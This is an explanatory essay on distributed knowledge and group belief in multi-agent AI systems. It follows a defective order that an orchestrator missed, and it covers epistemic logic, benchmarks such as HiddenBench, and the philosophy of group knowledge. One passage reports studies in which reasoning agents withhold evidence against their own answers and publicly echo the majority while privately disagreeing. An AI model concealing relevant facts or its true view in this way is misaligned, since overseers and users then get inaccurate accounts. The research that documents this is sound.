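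By the standard definitions, an agent knows everything that follows from its information. Halpern and Moses stress that it need not be aware of this knowledge or do any computation to obtain it. This has odd consequences in mathematics. Van der Hoek and his co-authors imagine three computer scientists working on a proof that P ≠ NP, a statement about which problems computers can solve quickly. Two of them have each proved a lemma, and the third has proved that the two lemmas together imply the theorem. Although this looks like a clear case of distributed knowledge, each scientist already knew the theorem before starting if mathematical truths hold in every possible situation.

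Language models fall far short of this ideal, as Feng and colleagues found when they tested models on hinted preferences. Halpern and Moses mention a stricter alternative, in which a processor knows only what is explicitly in a certain part of its storage. The choice matters little for order 402, since the inference takes one step once the two facts are side by side. It matters more when the facts are thousands of pages apart in a trace, where distributed knowledge may include conclusions that no reader would find.

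The definitions also assume that the members' information is true. Suppose subagent 1's record shows that batch 17 failed, but another component has read an older file showing that it passed. No situation fits both records, so the intersection is empty. Every statement is trivially true throughout an empty set, so the system would have "distributed knowledge" both that the order is defective and that it is sound. This cannot happen with real knowledge, because the actual situation is always in every member's set. Components that rely on fallible records have beliefs, some of them false, and combining those requires a different logic. *Graded Distributed Belief* (2025), for example, addresses this problem.

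If subagent 1 sometimes writes "passed" without opening the records, its report no longer rules out a failed test, even when the test did pass. A cautious designer might count something as distributed knowledge only if it would still follow if any one member's information were removed. The defect in order 402 would not qualify, because only one subagent supplies each of the two facts behind it.

A second component that checks each result helps most if the two make different mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formula for this. If the first component errs 10 percent of the time and the checker misses errors with the same probability, a wrong result gets through 1 percent of the time when the two failures are independent. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5 percent. Two runs of the same model may well make the same mistakes.

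Other assumptions are easier to overlook. Fagin and colleagues discuss an earlier model in which agents never forget, and the facts under discussion do not affect whether messages arrive. Under these conditions, agents who talk about the outside world can learn only what was already distributed knowledge among them. But if the fact in question is that the line from Alice to Bob works, Bob learns it when he receives Alice's "Hello", even though neither of them knew it before.

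Forgetting can remove distributed knowledge. If software clears the test result from subagent 1's context, the running models may no longer have distributed knowledge of the defect, although the trace still contains both facts. Whether the whole system has lost that knowledge depends on whether the trace counts as a member, so any claim about distributed knowledge needs to specify the group.

### Coordinated attack

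Some actions require more than one component to know the same fact. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals are on separate hills with the enemy between them, and they can win only if they attack at the same time. They have no plan in advance, they can communicate only through a messenger the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will.

General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A does not know this, so B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B does not know that it arrived, and so cannot be sure that A will attack. If A acknowledges it in turn, A does not know whether B received that message. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge of the form "A knows that B knows", but a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, which has infinitely many levels.

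Halpern and Moses prove that no set of rules for exchanging messages can solve the problem. Suppose some rules led to an attack after a certain number of deliveries. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the receiver would have to attack even if that message had been lost, so the message was unnecessary. The same argument applies to each earlier message, so the generals would attack even if no messages arrived. But without any messages they have no plan to attack. More generally, when messages may fail to arrive, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without it.

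Uncertainty about delivery time can prevent common knowledge even when delivery is reliable. Suppose a message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and the sender cannot tell which. Each further level of "I know that you know" then takes another second, so the two sides never reach common knowledge. If they share a clock and the message states when it was sent, then one second after that time they have common knowledge that it was sent.

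Engineers can usually manage with less. Under suitable assumptions about message delivery, the generals can ensure that if one attacks, the other very probably will too. Databases often require only that all copies accept a change within a short interval, so the copies can briefly disagree. A company might want one AI agent to recall a defective order and another to send a replacement, with neither acting alone. If messages between the agents can fail, no exchange of messages will guarantee this, and it would be simpler to give both jobs to one component. A shared file may help, but an agent that loaded it a minute ago may act on an old version.

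Agents that act in a fixed order need less than common knowledge. Moses proves that if one agent may act only after another, and the earlier action has a lasting precondition, the later agent must know that the earlier one knew the precondition held. A worker that may start only after a lead has approved a sound plan must therefore know that the lead knew the plan was sound. When software approves every plan automatically, as in Claude Code's experimental teams, a plan need not be sound to be approved, so the worker does not gain this knowledge from the approval.

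### What the orchestrator had to know

Only the orchestrator had to answer the customer, so answering did not require common knowledge. Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle specifies what the orchestrator did need to know. If φ is a necessary condition for an agent's action, then the agent's knowing φ is also a necessary condition for it. Suppose a bank requires its cash machines to pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Although this rule does not mention knowledge, a machine that has lost its connection to the bank must refuse Alice even if she has enough money, because it would have the same information if her account were empty.

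To prove this, suppose an agent acts without knowing φ. Then there is a possible situation in which the agent has the same information and φ is false. If its information determines what it does, it acts in that situation too, so φ is not a necessary condition for the action.

Applying this to "no known defects in order 402" requires deciding which condition the statement has to meet. There are at least three candidates, with different results in the four-situation model:

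| Condition for saying "no known defects" | Was it true? | Did the orchestrator know it? |
|---|---|---|
| The order contains no failed batch | No | No |
| No single component knows that it contains one | Yes | Yes |
| The components' combined information does not show that it contains one | No | No |

Under the second condition the orchestrator did nothing wrong. In this model no component sees both the test results and the contents of an order, so none can know of a defect in any of the four situations. The orchestrator can be sure of that without reading any records. A company could make the statement permanently acceptable by keeping the two kinds of record apart. The condition is therefore far too weak for a customer who wants to know whether the goods are safe.

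The first condition is arguably too strong, since a defect that no test has revealed does not make "no known defects" false. That leaves the third, which is about distributed knowledge and would have required the orchestrator to know that the records together did not reveal a defect. If it had asked about the exception, it would have learned that batch 17 had failed, and it could then have asked whether the order contained that batch.

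Even complete reports might not have been enough. In Moses's example of the largest number, the first agent may have received every number and still not know the answer, because it cannot rule out another agent that it has not heard from. A statement that there are no known defects likewise depends on no other relevant record existing. The orchestrator therefore needs to know what its subagents searched as well as what they found. The drawback, as with the cash machine, is that the orchestrator will sometimes have to withhold reassurance about a sound order.

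Moses proves the principle for actions that the agent's information completely determines, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. One can treat the random draws as part of the agent's information, as Halpern and Moses do in passing. The orchestrator learns nothing about batch 17 from the draws, so it still has to know the condition.

A more serious difficulty is that few companies could insist on certainty. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) proves a version for rules that allow occasional errors. The probability that a condition holds when an agent acts equals the average probability of the condition given the agent's information at those times. If an orchestrator's statement has to be true 99 percent of the times it is made, then the orchestrator's information must make it at least 90 percent probable in at least 90 percent of those cases.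 But if 99 percent of all orders were sound, an orchestrator could meet this standard by reassuring every customer without opening any records. A limit on the error rate across all orders is therefore a poor substitute for a rule about what the orchestrator must check in each case.

*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would enforce such rules. A language model suggests an action in a fixed format, and a separate program, the guard, permits it only if the action's precondition holds in an exact record of what each agent knows. The guard does not rely on a model's summary. In the paper's example, one agent may call another only if it does not yet know the other's secret, so the guard permits the first call and refuses a second. A person can authorise a different action or change a rule, but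 cannot make a failed condition count as true.

Nasiri and colleagues have specified this design but not built it. Their formal rules cover only calls in which two agents exchange all the secrets they know. Ordinary messages, such as "One exception logged", do not yet have an exact meaning in the system. To stop the orchestrator's reply, the guard would have needed a record of which batches order 402 contained and which test results the orchestrator had received. The result for batch 17 would have been missing from that record.

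## Whether models combine facts held separately

The defect in order 402 was distributed knowledge, because it followed from what the two subagents had read together, but a real system might not notice it. Researchers test this by dividing the facts behind a decision among several models, letting the models exchange messages and checking the answer. Most of these experiments use a method that social psychologists developed for human groups.

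### The hidden profile method

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile in 1985, a task for studying how groups pool what their members know. Every member receives the same shared facts, which favour a wrong option, and some private facts, which the group must pool to identify the right one. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that human groups given hidden profiles discussed shared facts much more than private ones, and chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

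*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapted the method for language models. In one of its tasks, four agents choose where to evacuate a village. Each agent receives the same seven facts, plus one private fact.

| Destination | Shared facts | Private facts |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there. Its hotels are ready with supplies. | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
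| East Town | A tunnel leads there. The town offers shelter and volunteers. | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire blocks the supply truck. |
| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there. Its school is usable but lacks privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails. | None |

The shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice, and no single private fact changes that. Agent 1 is told that the river is high but not that it is about to rise, and agent 2 is told about the dam but not how high the river is. Together, their facts imply that the bridge will soon flood. The other two private facts show that a fire has cut off the route through the tunnel. North Hill is the correct answer because the mudslide covers only the walking trails, so the villagers can still drive there. The two facts about order 402 were divided in much the same way.

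### Results on HiddenBench

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. They wrote three themselves, adapted five from studies of people, and selected the rest from 200 candidates that GPT-4.1 generated. GPT-4.1 attempted each candidate in ten sessions with all the facts and ten with the facts divided, without any discussion. Li and colleagues kept the 57 candidates on which accuracy was at least 80 percent with all the facts and at most 20 percent with the facts divided. When a group fails one of these tasks, it is therefore unlikely that the problem is too hard.

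Across 15 models, when the facts were divided among the agents in a group, the groups reached 30.1 percent accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for single models that had every fact. Accuracy is the share of agents that vote for the correct option. With three options, random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the average group did no better than chance. Discussion helped, since accuracy beforehand was only 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1 percent in groups and 98.1 percent when it had all the facts. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, accuracy was 75 percentage points lower in groups than with all the facts. A model's accuracy with complete information did not reliably predict how well its groups would do.

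Li and colleagues also gave their three handwritten tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who chatted for up to 15 minutes and earned a small payment for correct answers. The share of people choosing correctly rose from 12.5 percent before discussion to 38.5 percent afterwards, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had every fact from the start. For GPT-4.1, the share rose from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent with every fact. People did worse than GPT-4.1 when given complete information but were better at pooling separate facts. Discussion closed just over half the gap to their full-information score, but less than a third of the gap for GPT-4.1.

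Larger groups generally did worse, although groups of six did better than groups of five. With GPT-4.1, accuracy after discussion was 51.4 percent in groups of three, 32.1 percent in groups of four and 2.3 percent in groups of seven. But these groups did not all face the same problems, because Li and colleagues generated new tasks for groups of more than four, with only five tasks for each size.

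### Disclosing facts and using them

Longer discussions did not solve the problem. On the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and fell to 13.3 percent at 20. Telling the agents that their information differed raised accuracy to 36.7 percent, and instructing them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent, still well below 73.3 percent. Prompting one of the four agents to dissent roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 percent.

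Li and colleagues then compared several ways of communicating on 18 tasks:

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion, with another agent summarising each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Under the structured protocol, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason the leading option might be wrong. It then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The protocol does not reveal that the agents have different information. It also raised the accuracy of a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 4.3 to 74.3 percent.

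The scores for ordinary discussion on these 18 tasks are surprisingly low given that Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 55.0 percent on the whole benchmark, so the protocol's benefit may be smaller on other tasks. Still, the scores with full disclosure show that both models could combine the facts once they had them. They failed mainly because they didn't bring the facts into the discussion.

On other tasks, agents can communicate well and still fail. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested 54 configurations of agents that each held part of the data for a computation. The agents organised their communication suitably but often failed to compute the right joint answer. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, a Qwen model received a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form and found the entry it needed in 22 of 25 cases. With a larger reasoning allowance, it found the entry in all 25, so the earlier failures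 came from how the model used the message.

### Consilience

*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agents unchanged and adds a controller that steers the discussion. After each message, the controller can ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact, or ask one that has said little to contribute. It chooses among these requests using measures such as how far the agents disagree, whether the last message added evidence, and whether the group has become confident without much evidence. Requests for facts go to the agent that has spoken least, because it is the most likely to have something it hasn't shared. The controller does not answer the question or supply any evidence itself.

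Across 12 models on HiddenBench, agents with the facts divided among them averaged 26 percent when they spoke in a fixed order. With a controller based on simple rules, the average was 83 percent, 13 points higher than when every agent had all the facts and voted without discussion. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 43.1 to 100 percent with the controller, compared with 95.4 percent when every agent had all the facts. The comparison with fully informed agents somewhat favours Consilience, because its agents had several rounds to reason. On a second benchmark, about planning group travel, agents with all the facts and no discussion averaged 36.6 percent. Agents with divided facts averaged 49.8 percent with ordinary discussion and 66.8 percent with the best controller.

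Before each step, Consilience can try the available requests on copies of the discussion and replace the controller's choice if another would have scored much better. A statistical guarantee limits how far a proposed request is likely to fall short of the best one on the system's own measure of progress, but it doesn't cover whether the final answer is correct. A version without these trials averaged 84 percent over 15 models, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on them. Removing the option to bring in quiet agents reduced accuracy the most.

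### Why agents keep facts back

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In each round, an agent stated a public answer and could disclose one private fact. A separate query asked for its answer in private. From these records, Mansuri and colleagues estimated three rates:

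- c is how often an agent publicly gives the majority's answer when its own previous private answer was different.
- a is how often, in those cases, its private answer also changes to the majority's.
- γ (gamma) is the rate at which agents facing disagreement change from a wrong answer to the right one, minus the rate at which they change the other way.

In their mathematical model, a small correct minority grows only if

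c < γ / (γ + a).

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.55, so a correct minority can prevail only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55 percent of the time. On three of the four benchmarks, including HiddenBench, discussion helped less as c rose relative to the threshold. The result on the fourth was unclear. When the researchers' software replaced every public answer with the majority's, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared.

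The model tracks only whether opinions are right, and it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. Groups recovered when members shared private evidence. Language models that reason before answering tended to share facts that supported their own answer and withhold facts that pointed to the correct one. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. Turning reasoning off, or down to its lowest setting, increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested.

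Training can help models combine facts held separately. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a game in which each agent sees part of a table of ratings and the team must find the best option. An agent earns a reward when a rating it shares makes the correct option more probable given what its teammates know. A message that raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two teammates earns two bits before adjustments, while repeating a rating that everyone has earns nothing. Agents also earn rewards for asking for missing ratings and using the ones they receive. Three small models trained this way improved on all seven collaboration tasks not seen in training, including HiddenBench.

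### Results for newer models

Li and colleagues' HiddenBench results cover models up to the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 generation. Later results give little sign that newer models pool information better on their own. With agents speaking in a fixed order, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52 points lower than when given all the facts, close to the average gap of 51 points for the 15 earlier models. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had a gap of only 31 points.

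Mansuri and colleagues found large gains from discussion on HiddenBench with newer models. But they told each agent in the prompt that the others had private information, and their reply format included a fact to disclose in every round. Both changes make it easier for agents to pool facts, so the newer models may not account for all of the gains. These studies did not include the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

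### When one model collects the reports

HiddenBench's 30.1 percent figure does not estimate how often a product would catch a defect like the one in order 402, because the benchmark's setup differs from a typical composite AI system. Its agents are not told that their information differs, and they discuss as equals and vote. In a typical composite system, an orchestrator gives its subagents different tasks, so it can infer that they have read different things, and it writes the answer itself. The shared facts in HiddenBench are also misleading by design.

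*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It uses questions about contracts, company filings, medical papers and software, each with a set of facts that are all needed to support the answer. A coordinator questioned one participant at a time and then gave the final answer. Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the participants each held some of the facts than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the participants had to find their facts in source documents, as subagents usually do. The questions slightly favour the single model, because *TeamGym* includes only those that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly at least once with all the facts. Even so, putting one model in charge does not remove the difficulty of combining facts held separately.

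Part of the loss came from the coordinator's questions. On 59 finance problems, Park and colleagues compared the coordinator with a fixed speaking order in which each participant responded to the whole problem. The fixed order scored 17.8 points higher when each participant had one fact, and 31.4 points higher when one participant had all but one of the facts. Almost every participant with a necessary fact spoke, but the coordinator's questions were often too narrow to draw out everything it had. Listing the topics of a participant's facts and asking for evidence on each removed most of the additional loss. If an orchestrator asks subagent 1 only whether testing is finished, the subagent can correctly reply "tests complete" without mentioning batch 17. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tests the preceding step, whether an orchestrator's instructions give each subagent the right information.

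On legal problems, raising the limit on message length from 32 to 128 tokens also increased GPT-5.5's success rate, from 55.3 to 78.6 percent, but raising it to 256 brought no further gain. Additional messages can lower the success rate. In one test on 44 tax problems, participants who held none of the necessary facts still received source documents and sent messages about them. The final model succeeded 21.2 percent of the time with those messages and 68.9 percent without them, although the other participants' messages were the same.

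A report's content can matter more than its length. In one task from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, one agent knows a customer's requirements and another knows a product's specifications. Combining the agents' estimates of the probability that the product was suitable gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model answered all 60 correctly when the agents passed on the specifications themselves. Suppose there are two equally common types of connector, and one agent knows only which type was ordered while the other knows only which type was delivered. Each will correctly report a 50 percent chance of a match whatever it has seen, so nobody can tell from the two estimates whether the types match. Similarly, two risk scores for order 402 could not replace the batch number.

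When reports are too long to pass on in full, someone also has to decide which facts to keep. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, tested notes written for a separate model that makes the final decision. On HiddenBench, notes that favoured facts mentioned by few agents worked very well, but only because its private facts are the useful ones. Imel and colleagues built 480 tasks in which useful and misleading facts could each be either shared or private. On these tasks, favouring rare facts did no better on average than choosing at random. The deciding model also gave more weight to a fact when the notes attributed it to several agents, even though the experimenters had given those agents the same fact. In tasks with the usual hidden profile structure, removing the attributions raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. An orchestrator could make the same mistake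 by treating reports from three subagents as independent confirmation when all three had read the same outdated file.

The definition of distributed knowledge does not account for any of these differences. On Li and colleagues' 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's groups started with the same facts whether they scored 3.7 percent or 92.6 percent. Pooled information shows what a system could have concluded, but it doesn't reliably predict what the system will act on. To predict whether the supplier's system would catch the next defective order, an engineer would need to examine the orchestrator's requests to its subagents and check whether their reports must name the batches that failed.

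## When a group itself believes or knows

People often say that a committee believes a candidate is qualified, or that a company knows its product is faulty. They usually expect the group to give that answer when asked and to act on it, so they mean more than that someone could reach the conclusion by pooling the members' information. Philosophers disagree about what group belief and knowledge require, especially about how far a group's beliefs can differ from its members'.

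### Agreement, commitment and reasons

According to the summative view, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it. The philosopher Anthony Quinton, who defended this view in the 1970s, called talk of group beliefs "plainly metaphorical". He thought that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist it.

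Margaret Gilbert argues that a group doesn't believe something just because its members agree on it. Shokri (2025), in *Group Belief*, illustrates her argument with ten friends who each privately think that Banff is the best place to camp. None of them knows that the others agree, so if you ask one where the group wants to go, she will say that they haven't decided. Two groups with the same members can also hold different beliefs. A panel of experts might serve as both the modern and the classical jury in an art competition, and find a work worthy of a prize as one jury but not as the other.

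Gilbert also argues that a group can believe something its members do not privately believe. In *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, Gilbert and Pilchman describe a case in which Joe tells Karen it is a lovely day to say something pleasant, and Karen agrees to be agreeable. When Fred grumbles about the weather, Karen replies, "We think it's a lovely day!" Her reply seems correct whatever she and Joe privately think. On Gilbert's account, people collectively believe something if and only if they are jointly committed to believing it "as a body". If Joe now tells Fred that the weather is awful, Karen can object that he is going back on what they had settled.

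Shokri replies that joint commitment does not distinguish belief from pretence. Two chess players may agree to treat a captured black queen as a second white queen for the rest of the game, and keep to this, but neither believes that the piece is white. A composite AI system could easily be in a similar position. If every component is instructed to describe the company's products as safe, they may all do so whatever the records in their contexts show. It would be strange to say that the system therefore believes the products are safe.

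Jennifer Lackey ties a group's beliefs to what its members actually think. On her account, quoted in Nagel's *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation* (2023), a group believes a claim only if a significant percentage of its operative members, roughly those with the power to decide for it, believe it. Their reasons, taken together, must also not be "substantively incoherent". Lackey doesn't want a tobacco company's public statements to count as sincere merely because its board has officially accepted that smoking is harmless.

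Nagel questions the condition about reasons. Suppose half of an anti-vaccination group thinks that a company faked its data about a serious disease, while the other half thinks that the vaccine works but the disease is minor. Both halves conclude that the vaccine does not prevent serious illness. Their reasons conflict, so by Lackey's account the group does not believe this. But the shared conclusion helps predict the group's actions, such as opposing public spending on the vaccine. Nagel suggests that the group does believe it, but irrationally.

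### Three reviewers and two questions

A group can also form its views through a procedure, such as a vote. Suppose the equipment supplier adds three subagents to review order 402. Each reads all the records, some of them badly scanned, and decides whether batch 17 failed its safety test and whether the order contains batch 17.

| | Batch 17 failed | Order 402 contains batch 17 | Both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
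| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The orchestrator will find the order defective if it takes a vote on each premise and draws the conclusion itself, but sound if it takes a vote on the conclusion.

This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take an example from that literature in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The three judges divide in the same way as the reviewers. List and Pettit also describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each of three premises has majority support: the danger is serious, the device would work,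 and the loss of pay is bearable. Yet all three workers vote against buying the device, because each rejects a different premise.

Reviewers 2 and 3 reach the same conclusion for conflicting reasons, rather like the two halves of the anti-vaccination group. Reviewer 2 thinks the batch failed but went elsewhere, and reviewer 3 thinks it passed and is in the order. So Lackey's second condition seems to rule out saying that the group believes the order is sound. An orchestrator that receives only the final votes cannot detect this conflict.

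The choice of procedure affects how many defects the reviewers find. Suppose each reviewer answers each question correctly 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent. Voting on the premises then detects a defective order about 80 percent of the time, and voting on the conclusion about 70 percent. When only one of the two premises is true, voting on the premises raises a false alarm about 9 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for voting on the conclusion. For a safety check, the extra false alarms are probably worth accepting.

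### Why no voting rule removes the problem

List and Pettit prove that the problem is not specific to majority voting. They want the group's judgments to be complete, so that it accepts each statement or its negation. The judgments must also be consistent and deductively closed, meaning that the group accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts. No procedure can guarantee all this and also meet three conditions:

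- Universal domain: it works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on the members' judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The reviewers' votes show why. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that statements with the same number of supporters get the same result. "Batch 17 failed", "order 402 contains batch 17" and "they are not both true" have two supporters each, so the group must accept or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that the first two are both true, because it has rejected the statement that they are not. But then it must also accept that batch 17 failed, which it has rejected.

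The same argument works for any larger odd number of reviewers. One can add reviewers in pairs, where one accepts both premises and the other rejects both. Every pair adds one supporter for each of the three statements. For an even number of reviewers, a tie on whether both premises are true is enough, because that statement and its negation then have equal support.

A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these requirements. If it gives up universal domain, it relies on its members' views fitting together. Majority voting gives consistent judgments if an odd number of reviewers can be ordered in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The group's judgments then match those of the reviewer in the middle. Discussion may bring reviewers closer to this pattern, but a developer cannot count on it.

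Giving up anonymity means letting one member decide. Many composite AI systems already do this, because the orchestrator reads the reports and writes the answer. The result is then as consistent as the orchestrator. List and Pettit also mention an arrangement in which the chosen member decides only when the votes conflict.

A group can give up systematicity by voting on the premises and letting the conclusion follow from them. The members have to agree on which statements are premises, which is sometimes difficult. A reviewer who is sure that the order is sound could work backwards and conclude that one of the premises must be false. List later described a version in which different subgroups settle different premises. This version suits order 402 well, since one subagent could identify the batches that failed while another identified the batches in the order, and a simple program could compare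 the results.

A group that gives up completeness can leave some statements undecided. Its judgments are always consistent if it accepts only statements that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support, where k is the number of statements, counting a statement and its negation as one. Here k is 3, so more than two-thirds of the reviewers, meaning all three, must support a statement. They don't all agree on any statement in the table, so the group has no view on any of them. List and Pettit warn that a group run this way would often be unable to act. But for a question about safety, having no view may be the best result if the system then refers the question to a person.

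List and Pettit give an account of group agents, which are groups organised so that they have beliefs and aims of their own. A group that always votes on premises can reach a conclusion that all its members reject, as in the example of the workers, so its view isn't simply a count of theirs. A group agent also has to stay consistent over time. If a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, these decisions limit what it can consistently say in September about the rest of the budget. A composite system needs a memory store to stay consistent across sessions.

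### Knowledge divided among members

Bird, in *When is There a Group that Knows?*, considers whether scientific knowledge could belong to a social entity. On his account, a group can know something that no member knows. Pharr (2025), in *Are Philosophers Functionally Integrated Enough to Socially Know?*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for this:

1. The members depend heavily on one another through a division of labour.
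2. The group produces the claim as an output, for example in a journal article.
3. The group has sufficiently reliable ways of filtering out false claims, such as peer review.
4. The claim can serve as an input to the group's actions or to further inquiry.

Bird's main example is the community of semiconductor physicists, whose results feed into computer chips and particle accelerators. He also imagines Dr N, who publishes a finding in a reputable journal. After she dies, everyone forgets it, but Bird holds that the scientific community still knows it because scientists can look it up. In another of his cases, Dr Q makes a discovery but never publishes it, so Dr Q knows it but the community does not.

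Lackey objects that a group can rationally act on what it knows, but scientists who have all forgotten Dr N's finding could approve a drug that depends on it only by luck. In *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, Povich answers with an example that closely resembles a composite AI system. One program searches old papers for results that meet the community's standards, finds Dr N's, and sends it to a second program, which recommends developing a drug. Someone then clicks "approve" without ever having heard of the finding. Povich concludes that the community has acted on its knowledge, although no member was aware of it, because Dr N's paper contributed to the decision in the right way.

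The unread note about the supplier's suspension is in some ways like Dr N's paper. If a reliable process produced the note and a component could easily find it, the supplier's company arguably knew about the suspension in Bird's sense. The orchestrator did not know about it by Clark and Chalmers's test for stored beliefs. Both claims can be right, because the first is about the company and its archives and the second is about a single component. But on Bird's account, any organisation with good search software easily counts as knowing a great deal, since results it could use are treated as known even when nobody is using them.

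Conversely, everyone in a group may know something that the group does not. Bird uses the story of the emperor's new clothes to show this, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Knowing Science*. Subagents would be in a similar position if they had all noticed a defect but their report form had no field for it.

Habgood-Coote, in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, starts from the way people divide a question among themselves. Members of a rowing club hold a party, and each stays in one room and remembers everyone who came in. No member has a complete list of the guests, but it seems natural to say that the club knows who came. Habgood-Coote also reanalysed a 2014 study whose results fit this pattern. In it, 116 people read about a space agency whose specialists each know how to build one part of a shuttle. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement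 was 6.48 with the claim that the agency knew how to build the shuttle, and 3.10 with the claim that any member did.

On Habgood-Coote's account, a group knows the answer to a question when its members know parts of the answer that together make up the whole. This is close to distributed knowledge, but Habgood-Coote also requires that what the members know makes the group disposed to act on the answer in relevant tasks, under normal conditions and when following its own rules. Without this requirement, a space agency would know where an employee had left her keys merely because she knew.

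A string quartet illustrates the added requirement. The first violinist has memorised both violin parts, the viola player and cellist know their own, and the second violinist has learnt nothing. The players have all the necessary information between them, but the quartet does not know how to perform the piece in concert. What a group knows can also depend on the task. The same quartet might know how to record the piece, because the first violinist could record the two violin parts separately.

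### Order 402 and its copies

On almost all of these accounts, the supplier's original system did not believe or know that order 402 contained a failed batch.

| Account | Did it believe or know this? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summative view | No | No component believed it |
| Joint commitment | No | The components never committed themselves to it together |
| Group agent with an organised procedure | No | The orchestrator gave the final answer, and it found no known defects |
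| Operative members' beliefs and reasons | No | No operative component believed it |
| Social knowledge through division of labour | No | The system never produced this conclusion as an output |
| Parts of an answer | Depends on the system's rules | The subagents knew the parts, but the system may not have been able to act on them |

Habgood-Coote's account gives the least certain verdict. At a hearing on the attacks of 11 September 2001, the former national security adviser Samuel Berger said that the FBI "didn't know what it did know", because it had not shared reports about the attackers' flight training. Habgood-Coote thinks that the FBI did know but failed to act. This fits the availability requirement only if following its own rules would have led the FBI to act. Similarly, if the supplier's instructions required subagents to name every failed batch, "one exception logged" was a lapse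 and the system arguably knew about the defect. If the instructions allowed such a short report, the system did not know. A company could therefore reduce what its system knows by writing careless instructions, so someone may be at fault even when the system did not know.

Suppose order 403 also contains a failed batch, and the orchestrator gives the same records and instructions to three copies of one model. All three conclude that the order is defective, and the orchestrator tells the customer.

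On both the summative view and Lackey's, the system believes that the order is defective, but this belief depends on how many copies the orchestrator started. If it had started nine more copies and given them all one outdated file that showed a pass, three-quarters of the subagents would have believed the order was sound. Nagel raises a similar problem for Lackey by imagining a tobacco company that packs its board with people who sincerely think smoking is harmless, though finding nine such people is much harder than starting nine copies of a model.

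Identical judgments cannot produce a discursive dilemma, so any reasonable procedure gives the same answer. But the copies may make identical mistakes. With the 80 percent accuracy assumed earlier, three copies that always err together would find a defective order only 64 percent of the time, the same as a single reviewer, however they voted. Lackey's test for justified group belief requires that the members would still reach their conclusion after sharing all the evidence and discussing it rationally. Copies that all misread the same code in a test report might meet this requirement, because none of them would point out the mistake.

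On Gilbert's account, the three copies' agreement does not amount to a collective belief, because they have expressed nothing to one another. Pharr's version of Bird's account leaves open whether the system knows about the defect, because it gives only sufficient conditions for group knowledge, and the copies don't meet them since they do not divide the work. Habgood-Coote's account gives the simpler and more plausible result that the system knows, because each copy knows the whole answer and the system acts on it.

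The verdicts on order 402 would be the same even if both subagents were copies of one model. One subagent had read the test records and the other had read the contents of the order, so neither could replace the other.

### Do the components believe anything?

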